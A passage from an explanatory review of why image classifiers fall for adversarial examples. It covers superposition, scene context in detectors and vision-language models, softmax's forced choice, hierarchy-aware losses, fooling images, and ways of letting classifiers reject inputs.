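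Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a more recent network design, on four sets of photographs, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack they compared two lists covering the classes other than the original and the wrong one: how much the pixel change pushed each class's logit, and how much that class's direction overlapped with wₜ − wₛ. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the results were:

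| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In one example, a change that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". Networks trained from different random starting points had similar patterns of overlap, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. On this account, researchers can predict which classes an attack will disturb, and those classes should be much the same across networks.

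The correlations show how an attack moves through the last layer, but not why a change of two steps in 255 can move that layer's output so far. We would also expect part of the trend whatever the cause, since a two-dimensional layer has few directions to move in. Shi and colleagues report that these classifiers' robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the narrow layer shrank. If overlap between classes in the last layer were the main source of fragility, we would expect the widest version to be clearly more robust. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but these experiments did not measure it.

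Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but they don't claim it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and they suggest that superposition may be the main weakness when a network is short of capacity and matter less otherwise. Shi and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence in September 2026, also thought it was still unclear how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

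### Noise and transfer under the two accounts

Superposition and non-robust features offer different explanations for why adversarial changes look like noise. If networks rely on non-robust features, the change is real evidence for the wrong label that people cannot see. If the cause is superposition, the change is a mixture of small nudges to many otherwise unrelated features whose directions overlap. A person might understand each feature alone but not the mixture, which need not contain any evidence for the wrong label. In the block-sum task, the mixture contained too little evidence to change the right answer.

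In the relabelling experiment, networks learned correct labels from adversarial changes, so those changes must have carried usable information. This favours the non-robust feature account. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack built from interfering features still contains parts of useful features. That is possible, but they did not test it.

In both accounts, attacks transfer because networks learn shared features from similar data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the networks must also arrange those features in the same way. They tested this by changing which inputs in the block-sum task tended to be active together. Networks tend to keep features that are active together from interfering with each other, so correlations in the data limit the possible arrangements. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5% of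 attacks transferred. That share rose to 33% when inputs were active in linked pairs and to 98% when a single cycle linked all the classes.

Every network in that comparison used the same kind of evidence for the same classes, so shared predictive features cannot by themselves explain the rise from 5% to 98%. Photographs contain many correlations, which would help networks arrive at similar arrangements. The account is also consistent with Nakkiran's adversarial examples that fool only one network, since they could exploit an arrangement specific to that network. However, it does not obviously predict that a new network would learn nothing useful from them.

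The one link between superposition and missing context is that a network can safely share directions among features only because some combinations of features rarely occur. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks give opposite directions to features that never appear together. An attack works by producing combinations that ordinary pictures do not contain. A network might detect such combinations by checking whether its active features could plausibly occur together, even in a picture with no background, but ordinary training does not require this check.

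## How networks use the scene around an object

Experiments show that networks learn a good deal from backgrounds and that how well they name an object depends on where it appears. They therefore don't lack context in the sense of the scene around an object.

### What a background gives away

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained copies of AlexNet, an early deep network, on different parts of the same ImageNet photographs. They trained one copy on pictures cropped to the rectangle that annotators had drawn around the object, and another on pictures with that rectangle blacked out. The copy trained on backgrounds chose the right label out of 1,000 for 14.4% of test pictures, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

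To compare networks with people, the researchers merged the 1,000 labels into 127 broader ones. Volunteers who knew the list labelled 256 pictures, spending about two minutes on each.

| What the picture shows | AlexNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 75.3% | 81.3% |
| Background only | 41.7% | 18.4% |

The network was more than twice as good as people at guessing a missing object, but the comparison was uneven. The network had trained on 289,031 labelled backgrounds, and the volunteers had no comparable practice. The black rectangle also shows the missing object's size and proportions, which a network could learn to use.

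In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) replaced household objects in simulated rooms with unfamiliar shapes, following fixed rules about where each shape belonged. People could learn the rules from 40 short clips before they had to work out which shape was behind a black patch. They did better than chance even when the clips had no labels, but three networks that had also learned about scenes without labels did better still. The networks' advantage depended on the rules, and under one of the three sets of rules, people and networks did about equally well.

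An ordinary network still gets most of its evidence from the object. The AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on whole pictures labelled 58.2% of whole pictures correctly, 50.7% of cropped objects and 3.8% of backgrounds. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar crops and black rectangles. Backgrounds also affect a network trained without them. The copy trained on cropped objects labelled 60.8% of crops correctly, but only 33.4% of whole pictures.

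### Objects in the wrong place

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it "chair" at one. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book when the elephant was at some positions, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

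The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. They counted a position as affected if the boxes around the original objects overlapped their earlier boxes by less than half on average. 20.6% of positions were affected, but the figure was 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the original objects. Most of the disturbance therefore came from pasted objects that hid part of another object, though they sometimes also changed the boxes around objects they didn't cover.

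Surroundings can affect a label even when the detector has a clear view of the object. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". It still gave a wrong label when researchers blanked everything outside the cat's box, but the label changed to "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

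Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that detectors use the scene as evidence for what an object is, so an unlikely combination of objects can mislead them. This can't fully explain the errors, because copying an object to another place in its own picture had similar effects. Another possible cause is that pasting creates abrupt edges that real photographs lack. Detectors also delete any box drawn around an object if it overlaps a box with higher confidence, so losing one box can restore another and start a chain of changes. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reports a further guess, that people notice when a scene is confusing and look again, which these detectors cannot do. The experiment did not test whether this difference contributes to the errors.

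In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separately tested several ways a scene can be wrong. They used a 3D simulation of furnished apartments to make 15,773 pictures of objects from 36 categories. Some objects were in their usual places, while others floated without support, were two to four times their normal size, or appeared somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the object in a marked position.

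People recognised objects better in a normal scene than on a plain background, and they did worse when an object was the wrong size, floating or in the wrong place. Enlarging an object should make it easier to recognise, so the drop in accuracy for enlarged objects is good evidence that people use relative size. When small objects were both floating and in the wrong place, people did much worse than with no scene.

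Bomatter and colleagues also built a network, CRTNet, that handles the object and the scene separately and then combines two sets of label probabilities:

final answer = p × (answer from the object alone) + (1 − p) × (answer from object and scene).

Here p is the network's confidence, between 0 and 1, in its answer from the object alone. CRTNet's accuracy across 12 conditions had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. But a version that used only the answer from the object also reached 0.89, so the correlation is weak evidence that CRTNet and people use scenes in the same way.

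A second set of pictures, with objects cut out and pasted into photographs, gives a clearer comparison. DenseNet, an ordinary network, received only the object and a few pixels around it. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest objects:

| Object size and viewer | Original scene | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Minimal surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
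| Smallest, people | 56.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| Smallest, CRTNet | 50.2% | 43.9% | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| Smallest, DenseNet | 13.1% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Largest, people | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 77.4% |
| Largest, CRTNet | 92.9% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| Largest, DenseNet | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% | 74.9% |

People could type any word while the networks chose from a list, so differences within a row are more informative than differences between rows. Comparing the two pasted conditions also removes most of the effect of pasting. For the largest objects, an unfitting scene lowered accuracy by about 12 points for people, 21 for CRTNet, which receives the scene as input, and 4 for DenseNet, which does not. The wrong scene therefore misleads people too, at least at a glance. CRTNet can discount the scene, but its confidence p depends only on the object's appearance, not on whether the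 scene is unusual.

### Evidence from the object, expectation from the scene

Most recent tests use vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) treat the answer to a question such as "Is there a train in the image?" as depending on both the region where the object would be and the scene around it. If the region gives weak evidence, the answer tends to follow what would be expected in that scene. In one of their examples, GPT-5 found the mouse in a picture of an office but missed a prominent train. In another, it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

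Bayes' rule shows how the two sources should combine, if we assume that they are independent once we know whether the object is there:

odds of "yes" = odds given the scene × how many times likelier the region's pixels are if the object is present.

Suppose one office picture in 10,000 contains a train. If a region's pixels are 1,000 times more likely with a train than without one, the odds are still about 10 to 1 against a train, so "no train" is the better answer. If they are a million times more likely, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour. It can therefore be reasonable to miss an indistinct train in an office, but not an obvious one.

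In a pilot study, Li and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE, a standard test of whether models report the right objects, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". They changed the object in each question but kept the picture and the answer the same. For a picture of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, both of which were there. For a picture of a field with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, neither of which was there.

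They then built a benchmark of 2,000 questions. For the "yes" questions, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a picture and used it to pick out smaller objects that were unlikely to appear with them. For the "no" questions, they used a model that matches text to pictures to choose absent objects that suited a similar picture. The scores below are macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the "yes" and "no" questions. Guessing gives a score of about 50.

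| Model | Pilot, fitting objects | Pilot, incongruous questions | Full POPE | ORIC benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 88.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 88.6 | 78.6 |

The pilot probably makes the problem look larger than it is. It has only 50 questions, the researchers chose the new objects by hand, and a distant vehicle may be harder to see than a bat in any scene. On the full tests, the gap is 8 to 12 points, compared with about 40 in the pilot. The ORIC benchmark also has more small objects than POPE, but size does not explain the whole gap. GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects that were present on POPE and 84.3% of those on ORIC.

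GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and wrongly reported 11% of the expected objects that were absent.

Training on such cases helps a little. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions about other pictures, rewarding it for correct answers in the required format. Its score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Nearly all the improvement was on expected objects that were absent, where its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. The share of unexpected objects that it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

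### When the expectation should yield

Low scores on pictures of objects in unusual scenes do not by themselves prove that a network uses the scene badly. These tests select cases where the scene is misleading, so even an ideal reasoner with imperfect eyesight would do worse on them than on ordinary pictures. A stricter test is whether the scene ever lowers a network's average accuracy on ordinary photographs, because extra information should not do so if the network weighs it properly.

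In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) showed two models 2,392 objects from ordinary photographs, either in the full picture or alone on a grey background, and asked them to choose each object's name from eight options. The seven wrong names came from other kinds of scene, so recognising a kitchen should have made "stove" easier to choose.

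The background raised one model's accuracy, that of InternVL3.5-14B, from 76% to 91%. It lowered LLaVA 1.5-13B's accuracy from 71% to 62%, even though the scenes were ordinary. Clutter may explain part of this drop, since other objects in a full picture could interfere with identifying the right one.

LLaVA had learned which objects belong in which scenes, so its problem had another cause. Shown only an object and asked to choose among eight scenes, LLaVA picked the right one 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both scored about 85% when any scene in which the object sometimes appears counted as correct. When they misnamed the object, LLaVA still chose the right scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%.

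However, the models' answers about the object and the scene were not always consistent. Vilas and colleagues asked about each in a separate prompt, and LLaVA chose a scene that could plausibly contain the object it had named in only 62% of cases, compared with 84% for InternVL. So a model can learn which things occur together without using those associations to check its own answers. There is much stronger evidence that models learn these associations than that they can judge when to rely on what is visible instead.

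In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) varied how well an object fits its scene. They used an image generator to replace objects in photographs, such as a laptop in an office, with others closely, moderately or hardly related to the scene. Six vision-language models then had to name the object in a given region. Average accuracy was about 80% for the original objects, 50% for closely related replacements, and 40% for moderately or hardly related ones.

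Only about 10 points of this drop come from poor fit with the scene, since accuracy had already fallen by 30 points for replacements that fitted. Image generation alone doesn't explain those 30 points, because accuracy was also about 80% for generated objects of the original kind, such as a new laptop. The replacements may have been harder to name.

Obscuring parts of the picture gives better evidence. When the object hardly fitted the scene, adding more noise to the scene steadily improved the models' accuracy. With moderate noise over the object instead, the models still named original objects correctly about half the time, but their accuracy for replacements fell almost to zero. The models sensibly rely more on the scene when the object is unclear, but a scene that doesn't fit still causes them to misidentify some objects in plain view.

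Merlo and colleagues also examined attention in one small model, the weights that set how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. Attention was higher on objects that did not fit the scene, even when the model misnamed them. The same pattern appeared in a set of photographs without generated objects. This suggests that the model registers something unusual about a misplaced object even when it names the object incorrectly, but attention is only an indirect sign of what a model uses.

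These failures differ from the altered panda image, where the change was invisible and a forest background would have suited either animal. A scene could still reveal an attack if the target label doesn't fit it, and some detectors of adversarial examples use this idea.

### Pictures that contradict expectations in newer models

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied how a model answers when a picture contradicts the expected answer, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. They used only cases where the model gave the expected answer without the picture. With a clear picture, 11 openly available models gave the answer the picture supported in 64% to 82% of cases.

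The researchers blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted the results with the formula

log-odds that the picture wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the expectation) + c.

The weights on clarity (a) and expectation (b) were both clearly positive in ten of the models. In LLaVA-1.5, b is 0.22, so strengthening the expectation by one logit lowers the odds that the model follows the picture by about 20%. Adding the two factors on a log-odds scale is reasonable, because Bayes' rule combines independent evidence the same way. But together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in the models' decisions.

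The models used the right part of the picture. Blurring only the contradicting object, such as the eagle, lowered the picture's advantage by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey changed it by at most 0.13. Cropping the picture to the object did not correct the errors, and it made most of the models tested less likely to give the picture's answer, by up to 13 points. A question about what sits on a pirate's shoulder refers to the rest of the picture, so a crop may remove information that the model needs. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with COOCo.

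In other experiments too, models usually relied on visible evidence more than on expectation. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models reported an object's altered colour for 64% to 79% of clear pictures. As the visible colour became harder to make out, the expected colour had more influence on the answers of five of the six models.

Models can also rely too much on the picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested five models' prior knowledge about an object while showing them a picture that contradicted it. Accuracy was 86% to 96% without a conflict but fell to 17.7% to 55.7% with one, because the models described the picture instead. Giving less weight to expectations in every case would make this error worse. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) concludes that models lack a consistent policy, controllable through instructions, for when to use visual evidence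 and when to override it.

Worked examples in the prompt can change which cues a vision-language model attends to, without retraining. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that two models given such examples attended less to cues for the expected answer and more to cues for what the picture showed.

Newer models do fairly well when they only have to report whether an object is present. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes, each with one object that does not belong, and made versions with an object that does belong removed. Gemini 3 Flash answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%, while the older LLaVA-v1.5-7B managed 37.7%. Many of the questions began with a statement such as "I am certain there is no object in the image", so the misleading expectation came partly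 from the user, and the scores do not measure only how models use scenes.

Vankadaru and DuTell ran a shorter version of their tests on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three models were more likely to give the answer that matched the picture when the picture was clearer. They gave that answer for 83% to 91% of crops that showed the contradicting object, but for only 30% to 51% of random crops of the same size.

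Vision–language models still do poorly on more detailed questions about stranger pictures. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated scenes such as a boat in a bathroom, a cat towering over a city and a full glass of water floating in mid-air. They asked five-option questions about the objects' kinds, colours, numbers and positions, and about what was odd. The best closed-source model they tested answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96% for people.

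## Why a classifier accepts an absurd label

A person would immediately reject the label "fire engine" for a photograph of a panda. A standard classifier has no stage that could check whether a label makes sense, and neither softmax nor the usual training loss tests for this. Vision-language models learn which things occur together but do not reliably use that knowledge to check their answers.

### A choice with no way to decline

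Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the earlier example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 gave "panda" 87%, "gibbon" 12% and "bus" 2%. Logits of −5, −7 and −9 give the same probabilities. Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which might otherwise have shown that no label fits or that the picture is damaged. Training also gives this level no fixed meaning, because the loss does not depend on it. Experimenters can put people in a similar position by making them choose from a fixed list.

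One alternative gives each label its own yes-or-no probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the label's logit. Logits of −5, −7 and −9 give probabilities of about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%, so the classifier can reject all three labels.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two designs by giving digit classifiers 10,000 pictures of random noise. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A deep network with softmax made errors on 98.35% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 92.8%. With separate probabilities, it still made errors on 68%, so the forced choice explains only part of the problem. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%, which shows that the problem does not require a deep network. A model that responds only near stored patterns made no errors.

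### Every wrong label costs the same

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true label. If the network gives "panda" 27% for a picture of a panda, the loss is 1.31, whether the other 73% goes to "gibbon" or to "fire engine". Networks do tend to confuse things that look alike, but this loss does not reward them for choosing a similar wrong label over an absurd one.

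*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures how bad a classifier's mistakes are using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of categories. The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest category that contains both the true label and the wrong one. Two breeds of dog share a category low in the tree, while a dog and a lorry share only categories near the top. Over several years of ImageNet classifiers, the number of mistakes fell sharply, but their severity hardly changed.

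The researchers tried two changes to the loss. One splits the probability of a label into steps down the tree, such as the probability of "animal", then of "bear" given "animal", then of "panda" given "bear", and gives the steps near the top more weight. The other replaces the single correct label with soft labels, which spread the target probability over related classes. For a picture of class C, the target for label A is

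exp(−β d(A, C)) / (the sum of exp(−β d(B, C)) over every label B),

where d is the severity of confusing two classes, divided by the height of the tree. A smaller β gives related classes a larger share. The table shows the results for 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13.

| Training | Wrong answers | Average severity of wrong answers | Average severity over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
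| Ordinary loss | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Weighted steps, mild | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Weighted steps, strong | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, strong | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The third column makes the strong versions look better than they are. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues pointed out in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) that a network can lower its average severity by making extra mild mistakes. If a network makes 100 mistakes with an average severity of 7 and then adds 20 with a severity of 1, the average falls to 6, though no earlier mistake has improved. They found that this was mostly what had happened. The last column, which counts correct answers as zero, supports this finding. On a set of 1,010 plant and animal species, mild versions of both methods did reduce severity slightly without losing accuracy.

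Karthik and colleagues changed the rule for choosing a label but kept the network the same. Their rule picks the label with the lowest expected severity. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 40% to "fire engine", 35% to "panda" and 25% to "gibbon", and that confusing the two animals has a severity of 1 while confusing either with a fire engine has a severity of 3. The expected severity is 1.8 for "fire engine", 1.45 for "panda" and 1.55 for "gibbon", so the rule picks "panda".

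This rule is a simple plausibility check that uses knowledge of how labels are related to overrule the network's first choice. But it works only when the network is unsure. Karthik and colleagues proved that the rule never changes the answer if one label has a probability above 50%, whatever the tree looks like. GoogLeNet gave the altered panda a 99.3% probability of being a gibbon, so the rule would leave that label in place.

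Learning from language may help more than adjusting the loss. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, Liang and Davis (2025) found that CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with written descriptions, made fewer severe mistakes on ImageNet than vision transformers trained only on the usual labels. CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. They then used a language model to write descriptions that reflected the tree of categories. This reduced the average severity of mistakes only from 5.46 to 5.38 and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 77.1%.

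### Where altered pictures land

Wrong labels can follow a pattern even when all mistakes are penalised equally. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made adversarial examples on one network and recorded the wrong labels that other networks gave them. They used seven networks and about 19,000 photographs that all seven had labelled correctly. In 71% of the 289,244 cases, the wrong label was already among that network's top five predictions for the unaltered picture.

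Wrong labels also tended to come from the same WordNet group as the right one. The last column below shows what we would expect if the network picked a wrong label at random.

| Group | Labels in the group | Wrong labels from the same group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and their relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
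| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Mechanisms are the exception, probably because members of the group share a definition but don't look alike. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that many of these results are plausible confusions rather than real successes for an attacker.

The changes in this study were large, up to 38/255 per pixel value for one of the two attacks. The attacks aimed for a chosen label on the first network, but that label rarely carries over to a second network. The study therefore shows which labels altered pictures get when nobody controls the result on the network being fooled. Of the altered mammals, 86% still got a mammal's label, and "gibbon" for a panda fits this pattern. Absurd labels, such as Szegedy and colleagues' "ostrich" for unrelated objects, come more often from attackers who aim for them.

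Some researchers have therefore studied attacks that move an input's label from one broad group to another. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the resulting inputs hierarchical adversarial examples and treats them as more serious than confusions within a group. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) reports that introducing the classes gradually during adversarial training, following the tree, makes networks more robust and their mistakes under attack less severe. So training can make absurd labels rarer, although the classifier must still give every input a label.

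### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

A classifier can also label an unrecognisable picture with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such pictures by a process like selective breeding. They began with random pictures, changed them at random, and kept whichever version got the highest probability for each label. On MNIST, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable pictures that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

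For ImageNet, the classifier's confidence depended on how the researchers drew the pictures. When they changed pixels one at a time, the median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, though pictures for 45 labels reached 99%. When they used small formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained something typical of the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the animal's orange and the blue of water.

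The image labeled "baseball" needed only features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 labels, so it did not have to be round. Removing some copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the classifier's confidence a little, which means the extra copies had counted as evidence for the label. A person, though, would find an object with dozens of identical parts less convincing.

Nguyen and colleagues explained their results by noting that a classifier estimates p(y|X), the probability of a label y given a picture X, but not p(X), how likely such a picture is to occur. The region that a classifier assigns to "baseball" can therefore be far larger than the region that contains photographs of baseballs, and a picture deep inside the larger region can get a very high probability of being a baseball without resembling any of those photographs.

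Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks have this problem in almost every direction. Take any input x and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and acts as one weighted sum per label within each of them. Beyond some value of α, the input stays in a single region for good. From there on, the logit of label k is

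α (vₖ·x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed weights and a constant. The gap between the top logit and any other then grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability approaching 100%. With two labels and no constants, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and multiplying the input by 5 raises it to 99.995%.

The proof requires only that no two labels have identical weights in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing every logit by a constant is a common way to make networks less confident, but it does not help here because the gap between logits keeps growing.

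Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs within this range. They scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then moved every value back into the allowed range. On each of four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of these pictures.

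The theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, but the altered panda is extremely close to a real photograph. Both failures have the same cause, which is that a nearly linear network treats a larger weighted sum as stronger evidence, no matter how large the sum gets.

### Giving the classifier a way to refuse

Adding a label for meaningless images made a classifier harder to fool on ImageNet but not on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling images to the training data under a new label, trained a new network, and evolved new images to fool it. For ImageNet, the median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For MNIST, after 15 rounds of retraining, they could still evolve images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

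The ImageNet network had partly learned to recognise a style of drawing. It gave the rubbish label to 45 of 70 pictures that people had bred, using the same kind of formulas, to show recognisable things. A rubbish label covers only the kinds of rubbish that the designers thought to include in the training data, and an attacker can look for others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on random noise, but a single gradient step could turn the noise into a picture that fooled it.

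*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes an extra class that provably keeps confidence in the original labels from becoming arbitrarily high on inputs far from the data. In a ReLU network, the extra class eventually dominates the original labels as inputs move farther away. A constant extra logit could not guarantee this, because any logit that keeps rising would overtake it. The guarantee does not cover small changes to ordinary photographs.

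A classifier can also refuse to choose a label whenever its highest probability is below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes this method in its review of research on recognising inputs unlike the training data. Hein and colleagues tried to make such thresholds more useful by training networks to give every label the same probability when shown a noise picture. As in adversarial training, they searched around each noise picture for the version that made the network most confident, and trained on that version.

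The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Accepted" means the share of pictures that pass a threshold low enough to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Pictures shown | Ordinary training: average confidence | Accepted | Training on noise: average confidence | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Photographs of 100 other kinds of thing | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
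| Random noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% | 11.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% | 59.0% |

With the ordinary network, the threshold accepts adversarial examples more often than genuine pictures. Training on noise reduced the share of adversarial examples accepted to 59% without lowering accuracy, even though the training included no adversarial examples. But a randomly chosen adversarial example still got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen genuine picture about half the time. The training also didn't help the network reject photographs of unfamiliar things, which look much more like the training data than noise does.

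*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) describes a system meant to extract more from the probabilities than a single threshold can. It adds two classifiers that each receive the original classifier's full list of probabilities. The first flags likely errors. For each flagged picture, the second predicts whether the wrong label belongs to the same broad group as the right one, which the paper calls a human-like error, or to a different group. The system can therefore treat "gibbon" for a panda differently from "fire engine". But it can catch an error only if the probabilities show some sign of it, and they may show none for a confident adversarial example.

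Estimating p(X) would address the cause that Nguyen and colleagues identified, but doing so has proved difficult. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a model that learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, and it mislabeled 97.5% of the altered digits. Hein and colleagues cite later findings that such models can assign high probability to pictures from outside their training classes.

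### Why a sensible prior is not enough

Suppose a classifier did know how likely each label is in each scene. It could still accept an absurd one, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. An attacker alters a photograph of a desk in an office to make the classifier answer "train". Without the attack or the scene, assume that the two labels would be level, with log-odds of 0. If the office makes "train" 1,000 times less likely compared with "desk", Bayes' rule subtracts log 1,000, or 6.9. If the attack adds 20, the log-odds of "train" become

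0 − 6.9 + 20 = 13.1,

which is odds of about 490,000 to 1 in favour of the train.

A small input change can plausibly raise a score by 20. In the earlier example of a weighted sum, changing every pixel value by one step in 255 moved the score by 5.9, so four steps would move it by almost 24. To cancel an increase of 20, evidence from the office setting would have to make a train about 485 million times less likely.

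The calculation goes wrong because it takes the evidence at face value. A person looking at the same numbers might suspect the camera. Let r be the probability that the evidence is faulty, and suppose that faulty evidence points to a train this strongly as often as a real train would, whatever the picture shows. If the evidence would multiply the odds by L when taken at face value, it should now multiply them by only

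L / (1 − r + rL).

However large L becomes, the strength of the evidence cannot exceed 1/r. With a 1% chance of a fault, that limit is 100 to 1. Even at the limit, the office setting outweighs the evidence, and the odds are 10 to 1 against the train.

A classifier that allows for faulty evidence in this way would also reject a real train in an office, however clearly the picture showed it, because the same limit applies to genuine evidence. If it assumed only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, it would accept the real train at odds of 10 to 1, but it would also accept the attacker's train. To accept the real train and reject the attacker's, it needs a way to tell whether the evidence in a particular picture is faulty.

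### Evidence that comes from the instrument

It is harder to decide whether evidence is faulty if the faint patterns that networks use really predict labels, as the relabelling experiments suggest. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some of these patterns may be artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. Researchers have tended to treat the patterns either as noise or as real features of the data that people cannot see, and Buckner argues that they have overlooked this third possibility.

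An artefact can carry real information and still mislead anyone who does not know where it comes from. In the Doppler effect, for example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed. A listener who knows the cause will not make that mistake, and can even use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed. On this view, knowing that a pattern predicts labels is not enough to decide whether a classifier should rely on it.

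Buckner's argument fits the prior calculation well. People can discount a lens flare in a photograph because they know something about lenses. A standard classifier contains no comparable information about how its own layers transform a picture, so it has no basis for giving a suspicious pattern less weight.

The argument does not establish that the faint patterns are artefacts. Some could be real features that people cannot perceive, just as many birds see colour differences that we cannot. Whether a pattern counts as an artefact may also depend on the purpose, since a distortion that spoils one measurement can be useful in another. Buckner proposes sorting the patterns into types, finding out which network designs produce each type, and checking whether a pattern still appears when researchers analyse the same data with quite different methods.

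Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods already provides some evidence on the last of these tests. They found that non-robust features were of little use outside labelled training. We would expect this if many of those features were artefacts of labelled training, but other methods might also miss a real pattern because it is hard to learn.

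## How people respond to the same images

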